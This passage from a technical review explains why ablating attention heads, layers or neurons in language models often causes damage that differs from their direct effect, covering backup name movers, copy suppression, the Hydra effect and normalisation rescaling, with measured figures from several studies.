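The apparent damage also depends on the score used to measure it. An ablation can shift all the logits by the same amount, which changes the answer's raw logit without making the answer more or less likely. Oskin therefore recommends the margin, which is the answer's logit minus that of its strongest competitor.

Suppose the answer has a logit of 12 and its nearest rival has 9, and an ablation lowers them to 10 and 5. The margin grows from 3 to 5, so the answer becomes more probable relative to this rival, even though the 2-point drop in its raw logit looks like damage.

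The two scores disagreed about the direction of the effect far more often in some models than in others. At a typical number of removed components, they disagreed in 3% of cases in Oskin's baseline model, 5% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 30% in OLMo-2 1B and 39% in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the ratio of actual to predicted damage was negative when Oskin used raw logits. The finding that about half of the predicted damage occurs is therefore more reliable for the baseline model than a similar figure would be for GPT-2.

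McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda centred the logits, which also removes such a shift. But neither centring nor using the margin fully removes the effect of normalisation, which multiplies the logits by a common factor. If an ablation multiplies logits of 12 and 9 by 1.1, the margin grows from 3 to 3.3.

An ablation can also affect the centred logit and the margin differently. The centred logit is the answer's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, while the margin is the answer's logit minus that of one competing token. An ablation that raises only the competing token's logit reduces the margin but hardly changes the centred logit.

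### Where direct effect is a better guide

Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues found in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, are among the more favourable cases for using direct effect to measure what a head does. Such a head receives a representation of "Monday" that the first MLP layer has already processed, and writes a vector that raises the logit of "Tuesday". Because this route to the output is short, direct effect should capture much of what the head does.

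The earlier comparison for the successor head in Pythia-1.4B supports this, since sequence prompts accounted for nearly the same share of the head's benefit by direct effect as by total effect. But these shares describe only how the benefit is distributed over prompts, so both would stay about the same if later components cancelled half of the head's contribution everywhere. The close match is good evidence that direct effect identifies the prompts on which the head matters, but weaker evidence that it predicts the size of the damage.

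This head has several functions, so the choice of prompts matters. Gould and colleagues examined its behaviour on 128 randomly chosen passages from The Pile. Besides continuing sequences, it helped to complete acronyms, for example by raising the logit of "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". A forecast of ablation damage based on numbered lists might therefore be unreliable for other text.

Heads in the last layer are another plausible exception, since few components can respond to their removal. In a Pythia model only normalisation can, and a small change of scale offsets little of a large direct effect. If removing a head makes normalisation amplify the stream by 2%, a token with a logit of 10 regains roughly 0.2 logits. That is a tenth of a direct effect of 2, but all of a direct effect of 0.2. Direct effect and ablation damage can therefore differ even in the last layer, as the Pythia-1B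 results also show.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) give a third case. They looked for heads that retrieve answers from long texts when the answer depends on a passage's meaning and the model cannot just copy the words it attends to. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower", but its output pushes the model towards the correct answer, the name "Yuki".

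The LOCOS method splits a head's direct contribution to the answer by the position from which the head reads. The score is the contribution from the relevant passage minus the contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the passage's length. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position scores zero.

Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of six models in this way and ablated the highest-scoring ones. They measured the damage with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 0.401 to 0.321 with five heads ablated and to 0.000 with 50. It stayed between 0.358 and 0.402 when they ablated randomly chosen heads. It was still 0.292 when they ablated 50 heads chosen by the best competing method, which is based on whether heads attend to the token the model then produces.

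To test whether removing heads that write towards the answer always does harm, the researchers ablated the heads with the most negative scores. By their account, these heads make equally large contributions to the answer, but mostly from irrelevant positions. Ablating them did about as little harm as ablating random heads. A large direct contribution was therefore not enough to predict damage, and knowing where it came from improved the prediction.

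Two features of the experiment make this result harder to interpret. A head can also get a strongly negative score by pushing against the answer when it attends to the relevant passage, and removing such a head should do no harm. The researchers also replaced each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average one instead of deleting the head's output, so a head that draws on irrelevant text throughout the prompt might contribute much as before.

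The successful ablations also removed heads in groups. Removing 50 at once may take out some that would otherwise have compensated for each other. When Gema and colleagues ranked individual heads by activation patching, a causal test, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. They therefore describe the LOCOS heads as collectively important and do not claim that each one is indispensable.

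### Where each mismatch occurs

The table lists the three kinds of mismatch for components that push towards the answer or have no direct effect on it. The locations in the table are tendencies, since the same head can show different patterns on different tokens.

| Pattern | Where it occurs | Measured examples |
|---|---|---|
| Damage smaller than direct effect | Middle and late layers, including some last-layer heads | Later layers restored about 70% of the loss at middle layers in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied. Removing top contributors did 42–50% of the predicted damage in the baseline model of Oskin. |
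| Damage larger than direct effect | Early layers, and heads whose output later heads need | Early layers in the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no direct effect but did a lot of damage when ablated. |
| Damage opposite in sign to direct effect | Individual tokens, including for later-layer heads that lose less than their direct effect on average; some groups of heads | Rushing and Nanda found tokens on which removing a helpful head raised the correct logit. Gupta and colleagues found the same for a group of retrieval heads in Pythia-1B. |

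## Backup components that contribute more after an ablation

When ablating a component does less damage than its direct effect implies, a later component, called a backup, may have started contributing more to the answer. The best-documented backups are attention heads in GPT-2 small.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across these heads while checking their account of the IOI task. They wanted to confirm that the three name movers, which write "Mary" at the last position, copy names in general. To test this, they passed representations of names through each head's learned matrices and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

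The model seemed to have several copies of each type of head, so the researchers ablated all three known name movers at once to check for others they had missed. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

They then repeated the path-patching search that had led them to the name movers. Path patching replaces one head's output with its output on another prompt and lets the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. Heads that had contributed only slightly before now contributed the most. Of these, eight had no other known role and an effect above 2%, a cut-off the researchers call arbitrary. They named these eight backup name movers.

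These eight heads don't all behave alike in the intact model. Four resemble name movers, and two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both names. Another attends more to the first "John", and the last attends to the second "John". All eight contribute more after the ablation, but the cause of this change remained unclear.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the name movers' outputs with zeros on a single sentence template and measured how direct effects changed. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, although the name movers had contributed 2.52. The eight backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The other heads gained about as much as the backups, partly because the negative name movers, which write against the name they attend to, lowered the answer's logit less.

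### A later layer takes over

McGrath and colleagues saw something similar between whole layers of their 7-billion-parameter model. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

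They describe these first examples as largely anecdotal. Their later measurements on the full set of prompts showed that attention layers taking over explained only part of the compensation. Attention layers accounted for much more of the response after early-layer ablations than after later ones. At layer 23, where direct effect predicted compensation best, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer. The close fit at that layer is therefore not evidence of backup attention heads.

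The layer-level results also can't show which heads in layer 20 took over. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether layer 20 restored only the direct contribution to the answer or also supplied information that later layers would have read from layer 18.

It is not clear why a model would learn backup components, since nobody ablates its layers in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors backups. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They suggest that training may sometimes break components even without dropout, which would also favor backups, but they call this conjecture.

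### Why ablating one component at a time misses backups

Suppose a later component adds 3 to the logit for "Mary" if head A or head B signals that name. Removing either head alone leaves the logit unchanged because the other still signals the name. Removing both lowers it by 3. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, by contrast, the later component needs both signals, so removing either head eliminates the full 3. In an adder, each head contributes its own share. Chen and colleagues prove that removing parts from a normal run can't recover a complete OR gate. The alternative is to start from a run on an altered prompt and restore single components to their normal outputs. Restoring either A or B then brings back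 the full 3, which reveals both inputs of the OR gate. This procedure misses the inputs of an AND gate, so Chen and colleagues combine the two. In the language-model circuits they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function.

A backup name mover is harder to find than head A or B because it writes little towards the answer while the name movers work. Copying its normal output into another run would therefore restore little. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can even be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their construction amounts to

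logit = q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is gone, and b is the backup's output. As long as q is 1, b is multiplied by zero, so neither ablating the backup nor calculating its gradient (how much the logit responds to a small change in b) reveals anything. When q is 0, the logit depends entirely on b.

Testing every combination of heads would solve the problem in principle, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. They compared the full model with their 26-head circuit, which already included the eight backups, after removing the same heads from both. When they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. The circuit evidently still lacked components that matter under some ablations.

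### Conditional Co-Ablation step by step

Gong and colleagues narrow the search by asking which heads matter more once a particular set is gone. The researcher has to supply this primary set, which in their main experiment consists of the three name movers. They then do the following on 96 IOI prompts:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads in turn, and measure how much the logits change.
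3. Ablate the primary set and record the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads in turn again, and measure the change from the logits in step 3.
5. Subtract each head's change in step 2 from its change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the normal run. The measure has no sign, so a high score means ablating the head now changes the model's predictions more, whether or not it makes the right answer less likely.

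They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them in the intact model scored 0.60, and none of the eight documented backups made the top 20. Ranking them by the effect of ablating them after the primary set had been removed raised the AUC to 0.76, and subtracting the intact-model effect from this raised it to 0.94. This last ranking had six backups in the top 20, but only four in the top eight.

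The researchers also tested whether any sufficiently harmful ablation would have exposed the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of only 0.40. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so the method might just favour late heads. When the researchers ranked only the heads in those layers, the AUC was still 0.91, compared with 0.69 for single ablations. Holding normalisation at its original values raised the AUC for the full ranking to 0.98.

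Methods other than Conditional Co-Ablation also find the documented backups. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation, and ranking them by their attention to "Mary" scored 0.96. These methods work because the backups resemble the name movers in ways that a head's separate effect on the logits doesn't capture. Conditional Co-Ablation has the advantage that it can be used without knowing what the primary heads attend to.

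### A graded response

The backups' outputs grow roughly in proportion to the reduction in the name movers' outputs, with no obvious threshold. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' outputs grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. The average damage from also ablating one backup rose in similarly even steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. Randomly chosen heads showed no such growth. The backups' proportional response may mean that they were already coupled to the name movers in the intact model.

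The backups' combined direct effect roughly tripled after complete removal, although their outputs grew by only 15%. This suggests that the main change was in the content of their outputs. One of them, head 6 in layer 10, already attended strongly to "Mary" in the intact model, and its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

To test whether the backups' increased contribution helps preserve the answer, the researchers ablated the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, so other components or normalisation probably offset the rest. Holding the top eight heads from Conditional Co-Ablation fixed instead lowered the logit difference by 0.90, even though only four of them were documented backups. The documented list therefore probably omits some heads that compensate.

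The method's results are weaker outside this task. Across twelve test cases in GPT-2 small, covering four types of primary head, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it provided averaged only 0.12. In tests on eight other models, the primary set was induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the current token earlier. Ablating them together with ten heads chosen by Conditional Co-Ablation did an average of 6.7 times as much damage as ablating them with ten random heads. Choosing the heads with a gradient-based ranking computed on the intact models did slightly better, at 6.9 times.

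### Groups that cost more than the sum of their parts

A forecaster might hope to predict the damage from ablating a group by adding up the damage from ablating each member. The measurements by Gong and colleagues in GPT-2 small show how badly this can fail:

| Ablated heads | Sum of direct effects | Sum of single-head damages | Damage when ablated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
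| 8 backups | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The single-head damages of all eleven heads sum to about half the damage from ablating them together, and the sum of their direct effects is more than twice as large. For random groups of eleven heads, the single-head damages summed to approximately the joint damage. With all eleven heads ablated, the model kept about half of its original logit difference of 2.57.

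Additivity within a group of components does not rule out compensation from outside it. In the first row, the damages from ablating each name mover alone add up to almost exactly the damage from ablating all three together, even though the rest of the model compensates for most of their direct effect in both cases.

The largest departures from additivity come from an image classifier. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studied a family of models that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state. In the smallest model, ablating each of the six attention blocks separately lowered accuracy by amounts that add up to 3.0 percentage points. Ablating all six together lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times as much.

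Several large disturbances might compound in this way regardless of what information they remove. Kousar and Zia tested this by applying disturbances of the same size to the same blocks, but with the values shuffled across channels (the separate numbers in a block's output). Shuffling each block differently would also remove any tendency of the real disturbances to point in the same direction, so they also ran a version with one shuffle shared by all blocks in a stage of the network. With the shared shuffle, disturbing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of the losses from disturbing each block alone.

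Across three model sizes and both block types, ablating a group of blocks together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for shuffled disturbances with matched alignment. The size and alignment of the disturbances explain some, but far from all, of the compounding in these groups, and most of it for pairs of blocks. Of the four most strongly interacting pairs in the smallest model, only one compounded significantly more than its aligned control. The study did not measure direct effects, so it can't show whether any block increased its contribution to the right answer.

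The evidence from tabular models, which are transformers that predict missing labels in tables, is weaker. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that removing any one of the twelve main blocks of a model called TabICLv2 lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, while forcing all twelve to spread their attention evenly lowered it by 29 points. The larger drop suggests compounding but doesn't establish it, because twelve losses of almost 3 points could add up to nearly 36, and evening out a block's attention differs from removing the block.

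*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in tabular models after skipping any layer except the first. The researchers read out predictions at every later layer and checked whether performance recovered. But performance would also recover if the later layers contributed exactly what they always do and that was enough. Distinguishing this redundancy from a backup taking over requires measuring how the later layers' contributions change.

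### What non-additive damage can prove

Suppose ablating one component does damage of 0.3, ablating another does 0.4, and ablating both does 1.2. The joint damage is 0.5 more than the sum, so the damage from losing one component depends on whether the other is present. This is enough to reject a forecast made by adding the single damages, but not to conclude that either component changed its output. In the OR gate above, heads A and B each send the same signal whether or not the other is ablated, and the extra damage comes from the later component that reads them.

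The excess can also come from how one scores the model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads that promote the learned answer changed many of the model's answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any one head alone would not have. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%. The researchers treat this percentage as a measure of redundancy, but single ablations still lowered the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. If an answer leads by 3 logits and three heads each contribute 1.2 logits to that lead, removing one head leaves the answer unchanged and removing all three changes it, even though the damage in logits is additive and no head has compensated for another.

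Ablating a group of heads can also do less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating its parts separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested groups of heads that each include a model's five strongest induction heads. In four models, ablating the whole group did well under the combined damage of ablating those five heads and ablating the rest separately. An AND gate would produce this result, because removing either input already destroys the output and removing the other adds nothing. A group can contain both AND gates and OR gates, and their deviations from additivity may cancel. To show that a particular head is a backup, an experimenter therefore needs the two measurements available for the name movers: the head's direct effect before and after the ablation, and the further damage when the head is prevented from responding.

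## Suppression that weakens and normalisation that rescales after an ablation

Compensation can restore some of the logit lost to an ablation even when no backup component starts to promote the answer. A later component that was suppressing the answer can suppress it less, and the final normalisation can amplify what is left in the residual stream.

### Late MLP layers

In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the top-ranked token. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that had promoted this token, the MLP layers mostly still lowered its logit, but by less, and the pattern of contributions across layers kept its shape.

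Suppose the late MLP layers contribute −2 to the "baseball" logit in the normal run and −0.8 after the ablation. Their contribution rises by 1.2, the same change we would see if a backup head had started adding 1.2. We can tell the two cases apart by checking the contributions in the normal run, where a suppressing component's contribution is clearly negative.

This opposition is like the erasure in the toy function f = −x, except that in real models the later components usually cancel only part of the earlier signal. Rushing and Nanda use the term "anti-erasure" for the weakening of this opposition after an ablation.

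McGrath and colleagues point out that a layer of this kind may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because it responds to the model's developing prediction. They leave open what exactly it responds to and whether it also recalibrates the scores of other tokens.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Researchers know much more about one suppressing attention head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe its main function in three steps, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

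1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next, in this case "love".
2. The head picks up this prediction from the residual stream and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

This makes the correct continuation, "war", more probable. In an IOI prompt, however, earlier heads copy the correct answer, "Mary", so the same mechanism makes it less probable, though not enough to change the model's first choice. The head is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found on that task.

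The evidence for steps 2 and 3 comes partly from the head's learned matrices. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream at the current position contained only the prediction of one token. In 95.7% of cases, the head would attend to that token more than to any other in the vocabulary.

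They then tested how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this account explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the prediction of an attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Replacing the rest with averages preserved 76.9% of the head's direct influence on the model's output probabilities, but only 45% was preserved when they measured the absolute change in prediction error instead. Parts of the same procedure also preserved more than half of the influence of many other heads, which makes the 76.9% figure less distinctive.

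It is unclear why training produces such a head. It may curb overconfidence, and removing its direct effect turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. Alternatively, it may correct crude copying by earlier heads. McDougall and colleagues found that it made almost as many completions worse as it improved. They also found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker instances in Pythia models.

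### How much repair copy suppression explains

McDougall and colleagues measured how much copy suppression contributes to repair on the IOI task by ablating the three name movers and comparing each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. Two negative heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for 39% of the total change. After the ablation, the model predicted "Mary" less strongly, and the two heads attended less to that name and subtracted less from its logit.

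The 39% is a share of the changes in later components, so it excludes whatever the final normalisation restored. Most of the rest of those changes came from backup heads, which instead attend more to the name once the name movers stop copying it. The figure comes from one task in one small model.

Unlike backup behaviour, release can restore no more than a component was subtracting before the ablation. Gupta and colleagues measured this limit on IOI prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads normally reduced the logit difference by 0.41 logits, and they released 0.32 logits of this in the ten-head ablation. The reduction was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so release could offset a large loss in the smaller Pythia model but at most 0.2 logits in the larger one.

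The two negative heads in GPT-2 small also compensate for each other. The earlier one weakens the prediction of a copied word, leaving less for the later one to suppress, so the later one suppresses more when the earlier one is ablated. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of the earlier head's indirect effect on prediction error to its effect on the later head. Ablating a suppressing head could therefore raise the answer's logit by less than the head subtracts, because of the same compensation that makes damage forecasts for helpful heads fail.

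### Erasure or a common cause

A promoter and an opponent do not always form such a pair. If a third component drives both, as in the earlier example of x and −0.7x, ablating the promoter leaves the opposition in place. Rushing and Nanda use "erasure" only for cases with a causal link.

On the IOI task, a common cause is a serious possibility. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position before both the name movers and the negative heads run, so they could in principle direct each group to "Mary" separately, without the negative heads depending on the name movers' output.

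McDougall and colleagues tested the link by replacing only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences about unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". The difference in attention weight averaged 0.08 for the head in layer 10 and 0.0006 for the one in layer 11. If the link were due to a common cause, the negative heads would have continued to favour "Mary".

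A simple ablation can also show that one component affects a later one, because any change in the later component's contribution must come from the ablation, directly or through other components. Finding that the two contributions have opposite signs in the normal run is much weaker evidence, even if they rise and fall together over thousands of prompts, because a common cause would produce the same correlation.

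A forecaster can't predict how strong the release will be just from knowing that the link exists. Direct effect measures how strongly the name movers promote "Mary", but the negative heads also respond to other information in the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues split that output into the part that directly raises the "Mary" logit and the part that doesn't, and found that both influenced the negative heads' attention. The second part was slightly more important for the head in layer 10, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

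### Suppressing neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same mechanism inside MLP layers. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they picked the neuron whose direct effect had increased most. It typically had a negative direct effect in the normal run and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always promoted the right token, so measuring only its total direct effect would have hidden the suppression.

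A few neurons can provide a large share of the compensation after an ablation. The researchers ablated one late head in each of four models and examined the tokens on which that head had its highest direct effects. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of these tokens.

That result needs cautious interpretation because the researchers chose the top neuron separately for each token. The largest of 11,008 changes will usually be positive even if most of the changes are random. Many other neurons also lost some of their direct effect, so the gains of the top few can add up to more than the layer's net compensation. The top-ranked neurons in the other three models were mostly suppressors, but in Llama-7B only the first-ranked neuron was, judging by its median direct effect.

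The neurons that compensate also differ between prompts. For the head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each selected token. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of these tokens. They did observe, anecdotally, that the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt.

One explanation they suggest is that the compensating neurons include suppression neurons, which other researchers had found to lower the probabilities of groups of related tokens. A neuron that suppresses one group of tokens could not compensate by suppressing less when the answer belongs to another group. If this explanation is right, a prediction that some suppression neurons will suppress less after an ablation could hold across many prompts, but a prediction that names the neurons would usually fail on new prompts.

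### How normalisation restores a lost logit

When Rushing and Nanda froze the outputs of all later components after an ablation and let only the final normalisation adjust, the normalisation still restored a significant part of the lost logit. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all compensation.

Their formula for this effect is easiest to derive for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no attention head or MLP layer can respond. The logit in the normal run is r·u/σ, where r is the residual stream, u the answer's unembedding vector and σ the scale. Replacing the head's output c with c′ changes the stream to r + c′ − c and the scale to σ′. The new logit is therefore

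(r·u + (c′ − c)·u) / σ′

Dividing by σ′ is the same as dividing by σ and multiplying by the ratio σ/σ′, which we can call ρ. At the old scale, the first term is the normal logit and the second is −D, where D is the direct effect lost. So

logit after the ablation = ρ × (logit − D)

Subtracting the normal logit gives the change:

change in logit = (ρ − 1) × logit − ρ × D

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the expected loss, itself slightly amplified. If the stream keeps its size, ρ is 1 and the change is −D. If it shrinks, ρ is greater than 1.

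If the normal logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, then the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change of scale offsets 38% of the lost direct effect.

The restoration is so large because the ratio acts on the whole logit, to which the ablated head contributed only a twentieth. In terms of the earlier accounting, the normalisation term is

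N = (ρ − 1) × (logit − D + Δ)

where Δ is the change in later components and is zero here. N depends mainly on how high the logit already was. Two tokens on which a head has the same direct effect can therefore suffer different damage simply because the model was more confident about one of them.

Removing a helpful head even raises the logit when D is smaller than (1 − 1/ρ) times the normal logit, which is about 0.196 in the example. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on tokens where the head had a positive direct effect.

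However, rescaling can't restore the original answer once an ablation has changed it. Apart from a constant term in LayerNorm, rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If an ablation turns a 3-logit lead for "Mary" into a 0.5-logit lead for "John", a ratio of 1.02 increases John's lead to 0.51, which adds to the damage in the logit difference.

### Why ablation tends to shrink the stream

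The scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream (after subtracting the mean, in LayerNorm), so the question is why removing one vector from the sum usually makes the sum shorter. If q stands for everything in the stream except the head's output c, the squared length is

|q + c|² = |q|² + 2 q·c + |c|²

Zeroing the head removes the last two terms. This shortens the stream unless c points against the rest of the stream strongly enough that 2 q·c is negative and larger in magnitude than |c|². An output at right angles to the rest of the stream still adds length. For example, if q has length 10 and such an output has length 2, the full stream has length √104 ≈ 10.2, so zeroing the head gives a ratio of 10.2/10 = 1.02.

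Outputs that point in similar directions add more length, so Rushing and Nanda expect the stream to shrink most on the tokens where a head's direct effect is highest. If q·c is 6 in the same example, the full stream has length √116 ≈ 10.8, and zeroing the head gives a ratio of about 1.08.

Replacing the output with the head's output on unrelated text has a weaker effect, because the replacement has some length. With a replacement of length 2 at right angles to q, the ratio falls to exactly 1 in the first case, so normalisation restores nothing, and to about 1.06 in the second. An average output should lie between these two kinds of replacement, because outputs from different texts partly cancel when averaged and leave a shorter vector.

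Measurements on one last-layer head in Pythia-160M fit this order. Rushing and Nanda ablated it on 1 million tokens and kept the 2% where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 100% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% with its average output, and on 90.66% with its output from other text. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. Zeroing another last-layer head in the same model shortened the stream by about 5%, which would restore roughly half a logit to a token with a logit of 10. In GPT-2 small, they found a last-layer head for which all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

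### The share that normalisation restores

Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, limiting each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 as described earlier. In most of the models, the averages for many layers centred around 30%.

The researchers treat the 30% average as a sign that the mechanism matters but warn against reading it as a precise measurement. Given the limits on each percentage, it could mean that normalisation restores 30% on every token, or everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They consider the second reading partly right, because the amount restored often exceeds the direct effect. Individual heads within a layer also differ greatly.

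In some passages they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.5, with normalisation supplying 0.3, then normalisation has restored 30% of the direct effect but supplied 60% of the self-repair.

Normalisation also has a real but limited role in other measurements. Baroni and colleagues found a 49% discrepancy between frozen-scale and recomputed direct effects in GPT-2 small, which also comes from rescaling. The figure covers all heads on ordinary text, not just the top 2% of tokens, but it averages absolute errors and so doesn't show how often rescaling helped the answer.

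When Gupta and colleagues removed more and more retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits of the logit difference. Beyond about 140 heads, its contribution turned slightly negative. By its formula, N can be negative if the stream grows or if the remaining logit difference is negative.

The model also normalises the input to each attention and MLP layer, and an ablation changes those scales too. Any effect these changes have on later components counts towards Δ, so N understates the full influence of normalisation. Gong and colleagues removed this influence as well by fixing every LayerNorm scale in GPT-2 small at its value from the normal run. When they ablated the name movers, the ablation effects of the backup heads still grew about 81% as much as with free scales. Rescaling therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of the growth seen with free scales.

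### A much lower figure from another task

Ahmad and colleagues found a maximum of 4.5%, which seems to contradict the 30%. Their figure comes from an experiment on neurons that influence true-or-false judgements. They measured the size of the final residual stream in three of the models, using 50 pairs of statements for each, to check whether rescaling could explain how later units had responded.

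If only the scale had changed, every later unit's contribution would be multiplied by the same ratio. The researchers calculated the change this would cause in one prominent neuron per model and compared it with the change they observed. Rescaling predicted the wrong direction in half of the cases and accounted for only 0.2% to 4.5% of the observed change in the others. Some neurons also switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause because the ratio is positive.

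This is strong evidence that rescaling did not produce the changes in those neurons. But we can infer little from it about how much of a lost direct effect normalisation restores, because the two percentages measure different things. Both can come from the same ablation. In the earlier invented example, the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5. Suppose that a later neuron's contribution also goes from −0.2 to −0.1. Normalisation then restores 0.02 × 9.6 ≈ 0.19 logits, or 38% of the lost direct effect. Rescaling alone would have moved the neuron's contribution from −0.2 to −0.204, which is only 4% as large as the observed change and in the wrong direction. The ratio is the same in both calculations, but it multiplies the whole logit in the first and a single small contribution in the second.

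The interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues moved each influential neuron's activation towards its value on the opposite statement, and well past it in the strongest versions, rather than deleting anything. On true statements, the strongest intervention lengthened the residual stream by about 8% in the Gemma model and 12% in the Qwen model, so normalisation reduced the logits instead of amplifying them. The researchers accept that deletion usually shrinks the stream and that their audit does not carry over to deletion. They would still hold the normalisation scale fixed as a control in any experiment that deletes a component.

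## Whether compensation is a reaction to damage or an opposition already present

After an ablation, backup heads contribute more to the answer and suppressing components suppress it less. This may be a reaction that starts only when something is missing. Or later components may always adjust to the strength of earlier signals, in which case an ablation is a large change in one of those signals. The second possibility would be more useful for forecasting, because small changes to the intact model would then show how much compensation to expect.

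### An unfinished task

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token and many components each reduce the error in that guess. On the IOI task, an early component would write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so, and would probably also write a signal that the job is done. If a researcher ablated this head, the first signal would remain but the second would never appear, so a later head with the same ability would copy the name.

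To look for "done" signals, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into the residual stream that the same head reads. When they added between one and five times the original output of head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing. Other heads are self-reinforcing, and some show both responses.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also fit the hypothesis. On more general text, they sometimes copy names even in the intact model, and on the IOI task they start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups of heads therefore seem to respond to the same signal that a name needs copying.

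Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Induction heads and previous-token heads don't appear to be subject to self-repair, although this is only an informal observation. Every prompt may require these basic operations, so the model may have dedicated heads for them. More complex arrangements, such as the S-inhibition heads, may take too much capacity to repeat in several layers.

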